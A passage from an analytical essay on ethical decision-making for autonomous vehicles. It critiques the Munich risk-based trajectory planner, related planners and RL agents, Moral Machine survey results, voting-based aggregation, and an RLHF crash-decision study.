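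Dividing by *n* keeps the term between 0 and 1, so the same weights can be used on an empty road and at a busy junction. Within one scene, the division doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest total, but it does change how much that total counts against speed. Suppose only the car and a cyclist are in danger. Adding eighteen safe road users to the scene shrinks the term to a tenth of its value, so the same danger to the cyclist justifies only a tenth of the delay. This is an odd result, though the other terms of the risk cost may reduce the effect.

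Geisslinger gives an example of what the total leaves out. In one option, a person has a 50% chance of the worst possible harm, 1.0, and a second person is safe. In the other, both have a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The total risk is 0.5 in the first option and 0.6 in the second, so the utilitarian term favours loading everything onto one person. The equality term opposes this by averaging the differences between all pairs of road users:

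$$J_E(u) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \left|R_i(u) - R_j(u)\right|$$

Used on its own, the equality term could lead the algorithm to choose a far worse outcome, as Geisslinger and colleagues showed in 2021. Suppose one option is certain to kill two people, while the other gives one of them a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01 and leaves the second unharmed. The algorithm would choose the first option because both people face the same risk.

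They expected that combining this term with the others would prevent such results. It does in that extreme case, but a milder version of the problem remains. If the cyclist's risk is 0.02 and the car's is 0.01, the average is 0.015 and the difference is 0.01, so the cost with equal weights is 0.025. If a second trajectory makes a collision more likely, raising the car's risk to 0.02 and leaving the cyclist's unchanged, the average rises to 0.02 but the difference falls to zero, so the cost drops to 0.02. The planner would therefore choose the second trajectory, even though it is worse for the car and benefits no one.

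Philosophers call this levelling down, a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. It happens in this cost function whenever the equality term has more than half the weight of the total-risk term, however many road users there are. A lower equality weight would prevent it, but the Munich group's 2023 simulations weighted the two terms equally.

### The worst-case rule and Keeling's objections

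The third term looks only at the worst injury that anyone might suffer and ignores how likely the collision is:

$$J_M(u) = \left[\max_i H_i(u)\right]^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1$$

The group calls this the maximin principle and traces it to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that fair rules are those people would accept without knowing their own place in society. Derek Leben had already turned Rawls's idea into a crash algorithm in 2017. It estimates every person's chance of survival under each action and picks the action that is best for whoever would be worst off. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian.

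Keeling criticized Leben's algorithm in 2018 with three thought experiments. Geisslinger and colleagues answer the first by keeping probability and harm separate, because a chance of survival alone cannot distinguish a likely minor injury from an unlikely grave one. They concede the second, that the worst-case rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. In their example, one option gives a single person a 1% chance of a harm of 1 and leaves everyone else safe. In the other, that person and a whole group will certainly suffer a harm of 0.99. The worst-case rule picks the second option, no matter how large the group is.

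They still kept the term because, without it, a high chance of a minor injury and a low chance of a serious one can have the same risk value, and they wanted the planner to distinguish the two. They think suitable weights overcome all of Keeling's challenges.

In the trolley case, the combination gives the utilitarian answer. Total risk is 1 if the car kills one person and 5 if it kills five, while the worst harm is 1 either way. Geisslinger and colleagues also find a tie on equality, so any positive weight on total risk favors killing one. The tie on equality depends on leaving out the car, which their framework counts as a road user. With the car's zero risk included, the summed differences are 6 for killing one and 10 for killing five.

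Trolley cases are a poor test of the worst-case term, though, because every probability in them is one. On a real road, the probabilities are small, and the term behaves quite differently.

### A cyclist on one side and a barrier on the other

Take a car that has to pass between a cyclist and a barrier. Option A keeps away from the barrier and passes close to the cyclist. Option B does the reverse. The barrier is not a road user, but hitting it would hurt the people in the car, so the car's figures include that danger. (The 2021 framework includes fixed obstacles in its formula for the car's own risk and then sets them aside for simplicity.)

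| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist: probability × harm | 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.020 | 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 |
| Car: probability × harm | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010 | 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.020 |
| Total-risk term | 0.0150 | 0.0135 |
| Equality term | 0.0100 | 0.0130 |
| Sum of these two | 0.0250 | 0.0265 |
| Worst-case term (*γ* = 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sum of all three | 0.8250 | 0.7265 |

A purely utilitarian planner chooses B by a small margin. Adding the equality term with the same weight changes the choice to A, by an equally small margin of 0.0015. The worst-case term then changes it back to B with a difference of 0.1, which is 67 times as large, so the other two terms have almost no effect on the result.

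The planner chooses B because its worst possible injury is slightly less severe than A's. Many people would be happy with B because it cuts the cyclist's risk by almost two thirds, but that reduction doesn't determine the choice. If the probability of hitting the cyclist in B were 12% instead of 1%, her risk would be 0.084, more than four times as high as in A, and the car's would still be twice as high as in A. B would then be worse for everybody, but its cost would be 0.816, and the planner would still choose it.

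According to Geisslinger, the exponent *γ* brings the worst-case term into the same range as the others. In this example an exponent of 19 would do that, because 0.8<sup>19</sup> is about 0.014. The planner still picks B, even if the probability of hitting the cyclist there rises to 4%, which again makes B worse for both parties. This happens because the exponent makes the worst-case term smaller but doesn't make it depend on probability.

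Keeling's second objection therefore still applies to the combined formula. The other terms shrink as collisions become less likely, but the worst-case term does not, so a weight that gives sensible results when collisions are likely lets that term dominate when they are unlikely, as they are in almost all ordinary driving. The formula also has no minimum probability below which a possible collision stops counting, and a bell-shaped prediction never quite reaches zero. A programmer could add a minimum but would have to choose its value.

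The equality term also has a weakness, because someone who is not at risk can change the planner's choice. If the car detects one more pedestrian, on the far pavement, whom neither option endangers, the sum of the terms without the worst-case term becomes 0.0233 for A and 0.0223 for B, and the planner switches from A to B. Every comparison with a safe person adds to the inequality, and these comparisons add more for the option with the higher total risk.

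### A discount for responsibility

Pedestrians who know that an autonomous vehicle will always brake for them may start to walk out in front of it. Partly to discourage this, the last term lowers the weight of a road user's risk if that person is responsible for it. Each road user has a value *r*<sub>*i*</sub> from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the planner subtracts

$$J_R(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(u)\, R_i(u)$$

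from the cost, after multiplying it by a weight. Responsibility can arise in three ways. Someone may break a traffic rule, which the planner checks by computing the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally. A collision outside a cyclist's area is one that the cyclist had a duty to avoid. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small share, according to their vehicle's mass, because they bring most of the danger to the road. And a driver who could have prevented a collision, such as the one behind in a rear-end crash, is more responsible than the driver in front.

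The weight matters more than it seems. The preprint of the 2023 article uses the same weight, *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, for this term as for total risk, and says this ensures that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit. (The printed cost formula actually repeats the symbol for total risk at this point, which would cancel that term altogether, but the text makes clear what is meant.) The total-risk term is an average, however, and the responsibility term is a sum. A person's risk therefore enters the two terms together with the factor

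$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{n} - r_i\right)$$

and this is negative as soon as *r*<sub>*i*</sub> exceeds 1/*n*. With ten road users in view and a responsibility of 0.2 for a pedestrian who crosses on red, these terms would reward the car for putting him in more danger.

Geisslinger's dissertation recognises the danger and removes it. There the full risk cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B\left(J_B - \frac{J_R}{n}\right) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M$$

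and the factor becomes *w*<sub>*B*</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*n*, which is always positive. The pedestrian's risk now counts for 80% of its normal value. Levelling down remains possible through the equality term, which the correction does not touch.

Classic utilitarianism gives no reason for the discount in itself, since a serious injury is as bad for a careless person as for a careful one. A utilitarian could defend it only by its effects, if people behaved better because cars protected rule-breakers less. They would have to know about the discount and think of it at the kerb. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life, and they leave the values of *r* to future research.

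### A survey to set the weights

The 2023 article also leaves the three main weights open. To find values for them, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions, in which respondents chose between two ways of distributing risk over two people. In one example, the first option gives person 1 an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and person 2 no risk. The second gives person 1 a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and person 2 a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. Both options have the same total risk, so the choice shows whether someone cares more about equality or about the worst case.

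Geisslinger removed everyone who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of the 273 participants. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst case and 11.7% for equality. For about 81% of them, some set of weights matched all nine answers, compared with about 7% expected from random clicking. The three principles therefore describe these people's choices fairly well. The participants were mostly men in their twenties and mostly German, and Geisslinger had reached them through LinkedIn and the journal article.

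With these weights the planner no longer levels down, because equality has less than half the weight of total risk. The weight for the worst case is harder to apply to a car. The questions used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, at which all three terms are of similar size. They also used plain harm values, equivalent to an exponent of 1, while the planner uses a higher exponent to shrink the worst-case term. The car would therefore apply the participants' weight to a different quantity from the one they considered. Giving the worst case a third of the weight when collisions are likely does not imply agreeing that it should decide nearly everything when they are rare.

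### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for comparing planners. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic in Europe, the United States and China, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. The group compared three versions of the planner: an "ethical" one that used the cost function with equal weights, a "selfish" one that counted only the risk to the car itself, and a "standard" one that left risk out.

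Nearly all the risk values were close to zero, so the group looked at the 100 highest for each kind of road user. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks for everyone than the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk and other road users to clearly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the other groups because the same collision hurts them more.

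In the simulated collisions, however, vulnerable road users suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, and a larger test might well show a benefit. For now, the evidence that the planner protects cyclists is that it lowers its own estimate of their risk, which it was designed to do.

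The 2021 framework lists several sources of uncertainty, including sensor noise, mistaken classification and people hidden behind parked cars, but the 2023 planner models only the uncertainty in its predictions of how others will move. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, her risk is zero in every formula above. Tolksdorf and colleagues, who used the same neural network for predictions in their own planner, noticed that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments. They replaced its output with a simpler model's whenever it implied too much acceleration.

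Other road users in the scenarios follow fixed paths and do not react to the car, so avoiding a collision is always up to the car. For this reason, the group had to leave the responsibility term out of the evaluation. The error in the preprint's formula therefore cannot have affected the results, but the results also provide no evidence for the term.

The published code is also too slow for a moving car. Its repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, gives a time of about 48 hours to run all the scenarios on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. Geisslinger puts the number of trajectories to be planned at around a million, so each takes roughly 1.7 seconds of one thread's time, including writing log files. Optimised software would be faster, and TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) announced that the group would test the planner on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.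 Geisslinger and colleagues argue that imperfect solutions are no reason to delay a start.

### An agent trained on the same costs

Li and Okhrin, at the Technical University of Dresden, used the Munich formulas to train a car instead of having it evaluate them while driving. Their agent learns by reinforcement in a simulator, with rewards for making progress and driving smoothly. The risk cost is separate from the reward. Training looks for the behaviour, or policy *π*, with the highest expected reward whose expected total cost stays under a limit *η*:

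$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

Here *J* is the expected reward and *D* is the expected sum of the risk costs over time, with later costs counting for less. The method doesn't need a fixed weighting of risk against speed. But the limit applies to an average over many drives, so it doesn't rule out a single very dangerous manoeuvre.

Dangerous moments were so rare in training that the agent at first learned little from them. Li and Okhrin therefore had it revisit its most instructive memories more often, including those in which the risk cost had taken it by surprise. It trained on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in US cities, and they tested it on 75 others. These are the average risks, by the same formulas, with the strictest and the loosest cost limit:

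| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost, limit 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost, limit 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish cost, limit 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical cost, limit 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Most of the improvement for other people comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish agent cuts their risk by three quarters at the strict limit, because a car that avoids danger to itself also avoids much of the danger to others. The ethical cost reduces their risk further, but results vary so much between scenes that the two agents' ranges overlap heavily. Li and Okhrin stress that the ethical agent was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish one, which holds at the strict limit and at a middle limit of 0.75, but not at the loosest.

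The training method matters as much as the cost function, because a car may not learn the right criterion even when a programmer has written it down. In two versions, one without the extra attention to instructive memories and one without a network for remembering earlier moments, the agent with the ethical cost was more dangerous to others at the strict limit than its selfish counterpart (0.165 against 0.154 in the first, and 0.213 against 0.158 in the second).

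In one scene, on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the full agent stayed behind a cyclist while the other versions tried to squeeze past. In another, at a junction where it had right of way, it slowed down for a car that was pushing in from the side, where two of the other versions crashed.

Li and Okhrin left out the responsibility term and gave the other three equal weights, so their cost function also allows levelling down. Their technical settings also affect who counts. The agent receives data on the eight nearest vehicles and on up to four pedestrians and cyclists, so it has no information about a fifth. It gains 25 points for arriving, loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for driving off the road, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle. The simulator computed the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from their true future paths with some noise added, but no real car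 could know those paths.

### Risk as other road users see it

The 2026 planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues approaches fairness differently. It considers what information each party has, as well as how badly each would be hurt. When a self-driving car overtakes and cuts in sharply, its software has the exact planned path, but the driver it has just passed, who had it in the blind spot, doesn't know what it will do next. The planner therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's movements, and calculates one risk from the car's perspective and another from each road user's.

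This planner has an egoistic mode, which minimises only the car's risk, a collective mode, which minimises the mean of the car's risk and that of others, and an altruistic mode, which minimises only the average risk to others. Unlike the Munich planner, it adds up risk over the whole planning period, weighting each moment by how far ahead it lies. It also has no terms for equality, the worst case or responsibility, so its collective mode is close to a plain utilitarian sum.

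The collective mode reduced the risk to others while barely slowing the car. At T-junctions, the car covered within about 1% of the distance it covered in the egoistic mode, on average. The altruistic mode had the worst overall results of the three because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective mode did. In one left turn, the car went ahead of an approaching vehicle in the egoistic mode but waited in the other two.

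These results suggest that counting everyone achieves a good part of what the Munich group wanted from the equality and worst-case terms. They do not prove that those terms are unnecessary, because the parties in the simulated scenarios are much more alike than a truck and a cyclist, and a plain sum is least likely to be unfair when the parties are similar.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner for calculating risk only from the car's point of view and for ignoring that a collision may be worse for one side. The first criticism is half right, because although the planner assigns a risk to everyone, it uses one probability of collision for both sides, based on the car's own predictions. The second is wrong, because the harm model gives each party its own change in velocity and has a separate curve for people without a vehicle around them. Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite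 a published comment by Kirchmair and Paulo, who objected that the Munich principles can directly conflict with each other. The cyclist and the barrier are an example of such a conflict.

The new planner's main idea depends on how predictable a car is to the people around it, but hardly any models of this exist. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore set people's uncertainty about the car by hand to low, moderate or high, using the same value for everyone in a scene. A car on the road would have to estimate this uncertainty for each driver and cyclist, including whether they have seen the car at all.

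Both planners also count only collisions that involve the car itself. If the car passes so close to a cyclist that she swerves into the path of a truck, the formulas leave out the risk that the truck will hit her.

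## Taking the weights from people's choices: the Moral Machine and learning from human feedback

The designers of the Midlands steering system and the Munich planner had to choose their own weights, because utilitarian theory does not supply any. Some researchers have asked the public instead, and the largest of these surveys reached more than two million people.

### Approving of a car and buying it

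Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *Driving on autopilot*, asked Americans whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians. Their six online surveys in 2015 had 1,928 participants in total, Science News reported. People generally disapproved of sacrificing a passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose sharply with the number of pedestrians the car could save. In one survey, 76% said sacrificing one passenger was more moral than killing ten pedestrians. The pattern held even when participants imagined family members in the car with them.

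Yet people would rather buy a car that puts its occupants first, a result Shariff discussed in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Each buyer does best if everyone else's car minimises total harm and their own car protects them.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a law requiring harm-minimising cars could therefore increase deaths by delaying the switch to a safer technology. For illustration, suppose human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year, autonomous vehicles that protect their passengers would cause 20, and harm-minimising ones would cause 19. If the law kept just 5% of drivers in their old cars, about 23 people would die each year, compared with 20 if everyone switched to passenger-protecting vehicles.

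In the surveys, a passenger counts about the same as a pedestrian if the weights come from people's moral judgements, and for more if they come from what people want to buy. A utilitarian would count both equally and treat people's reluctance to buy a car programmed that way as one of the later effects that a cost function leaves out.

### Forty million decisions

Ordinary surveys can vary only a few features of a crash at a time, because a dozen features combine into millions of scenarios. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, including Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, avoided this limit in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) by using a game-like website. It collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

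A session consisted of 13 accidents. In a typical one, a car's brakes had failed, and it could stay on course or swerve. Pictures showed who would die in each case, and the user clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one scenario, the car could kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Such choices occasionally come up in real life. Scientific American describes a truck driver in Ithaca, New York, who lost his brakes on a hill in 2014 and had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and the crash killed a bartender.

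The scenarios varied nine factors. To measure the influence of each, Awad and colleagues took the probability that users spared characters with a certain feature and subtracted the probability that they spared characters with the opposite feature, averaging over everything else in the scenarios. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

| Preference | Difference in probability |
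|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.51 means that users spared the larger group roughly three times out of four. This strongly supports counting lives, though a strict utilitarian would spare the larger group far more often. The preference for the young may be consistent with utilitarianism, since a child who dies loses more years of life than an adult. The preference for executives over homeless people is much harder to defend. The German ban on weighing personal characteristics rules out both preferences.

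The global figures also average over differences between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their users' preferences. Users in the cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia gave much less weight to youth than users in the other two. Users in countries with more economic inequality favoured people of high status more strongly. A carmaker that adopted the global averages would apply a compromise that users in many countries had not chosen. The users were also self-selected visitors to the website, not a representative sample of any population.

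The biggest gap for a programmer is that almost every outcome in these scenarios is certain and fatal, as in a trolley case. Users never had to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death, or how much delay would justify a small risk to a cyclist, so a programmer cannot use their answers to set the Munich planner's weights for ordinary traffic.

### Turning the answers into a vote

A dilemma on the road will rarely match one that people have already judged. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) therefore used Moral Machine data, with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, to predict how people would vote on new dilemmas. They described each option as a list of numbers, *x*, for the number of victims and features such as their age, gender and health.

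The method first fits a separate model to each voter. Voter *i* gets a list of weights, *β*<sub>*i*</sub>, with one weight for each feature. Multiplying every feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's average score, *β*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x*. People do not always answer consistently, so the model adds random noise to each score, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of one half. The difference between two scores then has a variance of one, and the probability that the voter prefers option *x* to option *y* is

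$$P_i(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\beta_i \cdot x - \beta_i \cdot y\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. Suppose a voter's weights are −0.5 for each dead pedestrian and −0.3 for each dead passenger. Killing two pedestrians scores −1.0 and killing one passenger scores −0.3, so the difference is 0.7, and the model expects this voter to sacrifice the passenger 76% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best match the choices the voter actually made.

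The method then averages all voters' weights into a single list that represents society as a whole. When a car faces a dilemma, it uses these average weights to score each option and picks the one that scores highest.

This counts as voting because Noothigattu and colleagues treat the averaged model's probabilities as an electorate. The model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the options, and a ranking with a probability of 30% is held by 30% of the imaginary voters. An election also needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule can change the winner. For instance, plurality voting counts only first places, while the Borda count awards points for every position.

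Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule makes no difference here. The option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. This holds because every option's score has the same amount of noise. If option *a* has a higher average score than option *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. So for each imaginary ballot that favours *b*, there is a matching one that favours *a* and is at least as common.

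So the car computes one weighted sum for each option instead of counting ballots. This sum is equivalent to a cost function with the sign reversed. If the features are numbers of victims, each further death of the same kind of person changes the sum by the same amount, as in a utilitarian total. Unlike in a utilitarian total, however, the public's weights can make one kind of person count for more than another.

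The theorem applies only after the averaging, and averaging gives more influence to people with firm views. For example, suppose two of three voters lean towards sparing a pedestrian over a passenger, with a score difference of 0.8 each, and the third strongly favours sparing the passenger, with a difference of −2. If each voted many times, the pedestrian would get 53% of the votes. But the average difference is −0.13, so the car would spare the passenger. With more than a million voters, such reversals probably happen only when the vote is close.

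Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's moral views may give better results than relying on any one person's, because individual errors cancel out. But this only works for errors that differ from person to person. If most visitors to the website favour executives over homeless people, averaging preserves the bias and gives it the authority of a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only as a last resort, for dilemmas that neither technical measures nor the law can resolve. Applying the law first would filter out some biases, but only where a law exists.

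### An option to treat people equally

Users of the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore someone's sex or social status. They had to pick one group to die, so the format may have produced some of their preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should save. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

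When participants had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. With that option, the share who preferred saving children over elderly people fell from 96.1% to 22.2%. Even the share who preferred saving more lives fell, from 99.6% to 60.0%, with 39.7% wanting equal treatment.

The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because the equal-treatment option was the only one that did not mention killing. Awad and colleagues raised this objection in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, noting that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had tried to address the problem in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the feature in question. Large majorities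 still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal characteristics.

Awad and colleagues also let users adjust nine sliders after the 13 accidents to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who did, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people who cross legally all stayed strong. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. The only clear reversal was on social status, where users had favoured high-status people in the scenarios but chose equal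 treatment on the slider.

This reply is weaker than the number of users suggests. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people may not like to contradict themselves. The sliders do show that the preference for higher status was partly an artefact, which is a good reason to distrust weights taken directly from forced choices.

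The people who chose "equally" may also have meant different things by it. A utilitarian treats the lives of the many and the few equally by counting each person once, and therefore saves the larger group. Someone else might take the same words to mean tossing a coin to decide which group to save.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that most people want impartiality. Impartiality only specifies what a car should ignore, so a programmer still needs a rule for what it should do. They gave 102 people dilemmas between two individuals and described the impartial option as a concrete rule. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random, and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

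The most popular rule, staying on course, can cause unnecessary deaths. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman imagine a car heading for a mother and her child. It can swerve one way and kill only the child, or the other way and kill only the mother. Staying on course is impartial, but it kills both. The researchers suggest combining rules, so that the car first rules out any option with an unnecessary death and then chooses at random. Their participants were much less impartial about age than about gender or status, and a majority wanted to save the child rather than follow any of the impartial rules.

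| How researchers asked | Save more lives | Save the young |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (Bigman and Gray) | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Option to "treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 60.0% | 22.2% |
| Option to kill and save without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray) | 81.6% | 38.8% |
| Impartial option as a concrete rule (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman) | not asked | 58.8% |

Support for saving more lives holds up under every change of wording. Support for saving the young ranges from 22% to 96%, so it would be reckless to derive a weight for age from any one of these surveys. Once the unstable preferences are removed, the public's main remaining preference is to save more lives, which a utilitarian programmer would have included without a survey.

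### The disputed 81.6%

The third row of the table is disputed. In their book on regulating dilemmas with self-driving cars, Paulo and Kirchmair cite the 81.6% as evidence that people want to save the larger group even when they can choose equality. Reviewing the book in *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) objected that they seemed to have reversed the figures. According to the supplement to Bigman and Gray's paper, 81.6% preferred equal treatment and only 17.9% wanted to save more lives. If that were right, most people would abandon the most stable preference in this research once they could choose equal treatment.

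Hölzer read the supplement correctly, but its second table reverses the numbers for this question. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair explain this in a note to their 2024 chapter and say that Bigman confirmed the mistake to them. The book's figures are therefore right.

The other results support the correction. Awad and colleagues calculated that the new wording reduced the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A fall from 39.7% to 17.9% is within that range, while a rise to 81.6% would be a large change in the opposite direction. Bigman and Gray also name lawfulness as the only substantial departure from the first study, which would be odd if support for saving more lives had dropped from 60% to 18%.

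### What public preferences can contribute

Even a stable preference might be morally wrong. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine useless and compared it to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like. On this view, clicking an answer in a game is nothing like making a considered moral judgement.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair accept that a poll cannot settle what is right, but think Harris goes too far in dismissing it. Somebody has to write the rules for these cars, and in a democracy lawmakers may respond to what citizens want as long as they respect constitutional rights. Leaving the matter to philosophers would not avoid unreliable intuitions, since studies have found that the order and wording of a case influence professional philosophers too. Paulo and his colleagues also see a limit to majority rule. If 70% of a population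 is elderly and votes to save the elderly, the vote shows little more than that the elderly are the majority.

Bonnefon has taken a similar view, explaining that the researchers included social status partly to make clear that nobody should blindly follow the results when programming a car.

In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair recommend a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane developed. Researchers first screen public preferences for bias and then compare them with several serious moral theories. A policy has a stronger case the more it agrees with both. Saving more lives does well by this standard, because it has wide public support and follows directly from utilitarianism. Favouring the young does worse, because the public's answers vary with the question asked.

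Hölzer objects that the method leaves open how to balance preferences against theories when they conflict, which is where a programmer would most need help. Hölzer would also exclude preferences that no car could act on. Current systems cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and cannot always detect how many people are present. Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in a crash.

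### An agent trained on two people's judgements

The voting system uses weights that anyone can inspect. A more recent approach trains a neural network on people's judgements without stating them as explicit weights. It uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to make chatbots more helpful. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

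*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) applied this to crashes. Its network takes over from the ordinary driving software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. Braking and accelerating are blocked, so the network cannot choose to reduce the speed of the impact.

The team wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario consists of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. Every scenario has a utilitarian label, the action that kills the fewest pedestrians. That action is staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40.

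Two college students or staff, neither of whom had studied ethics, then compared pairs of simulated actions and picked the more ethical one. The reward model gives each action a score *R*, and the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This closely resembles the voting system's model, with a slightly different S-shaped curve. But here *R* comes from a neural network, so nobody can read off how much a pedestrian counts. During training, the learned score makes up 70% of the reward and fixed safety rules make up the other 30%.

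After two million training steps, the agent matched the utilitarian label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When it trained directly on a reward that the team had written, without human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

Always answering "swerve left" would be correct in 50% of the full set, so if the test scenarios have a similar mix, the agent did worse than a program that ignores the road. The 90.3% is also not directly comparable with the 42.5%. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%, so it must come from some other measurement. It is also a peak during training, which makes the agent look better than a final test result would.

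### Did the agent learn self-sacrifice?

Mbrice and colleagues think the agent accurately learned the values of its two annotators. They write that it chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios because the annotators had rewarded heroism and disliked actively redirecting harm. They conclude that an agent trained this way learns ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

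The agent's answers suggest a simpler explanation. It never chose to swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios. That was the correct answer in half of them, so the agent was bound to be wrong about half the time, whatever its values. If the test set has the same mix as the full set, about 20 of its scenarios called for staying on course or swerving right, and the agent answered 17 of those correctly. It seems to have learned the utilitarian rule quite well for those two actions, but not for swerving left.

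A dislike of redirecting harm would not produce this pattern, because it should discourage swerving in either direction, and the agent was willing to swerve right. Such a strong dislike would also be unusual, since the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine measured in the Moral Machine.

Self-sacrifice is an even less likely explanation, because the utilitarian label is based only on pedestrian deaths. An agent that sacrifices its passengers to save pedestrians would match the label, however many passengers died. Self-sacrifice would count as an error only if it also failed to minimise pedestrian deaths, and people are unlikely to admire a sacrifice of that kind.

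In the caption to a chart of the training rewards, Mbrice and colleagues instead attribute the decline to a reward model that had fitted the noise in the human comparisons. This explanation is more plausible, since there were only two annotators. A few unrepresentative comparisons could have given left swerves a low score, and the agent would then have learned to avoid them.

They also ran a "Kantian" version, in which the correct answer was always to stay on course. The agent learned it reliably, which they take as proof that the training software worked. But a constant answer is the easiest kind to learn, and a system with a fault affecting only left swerves would have passed the same test. Removing human feedback is also inconclusive, because it removes the annotators' opinions and the reward model's errors at the same time.

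Two checks would distinguish between these explanations. The team could count how often the annotators preferred the action with more deaths, which the paper does not report. It could also replace them with a simulated annotator that always prefers fewer deaths. If the agent still did not swerve left, human values would not be the cause. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding concerns only these two people and call for a larger study.

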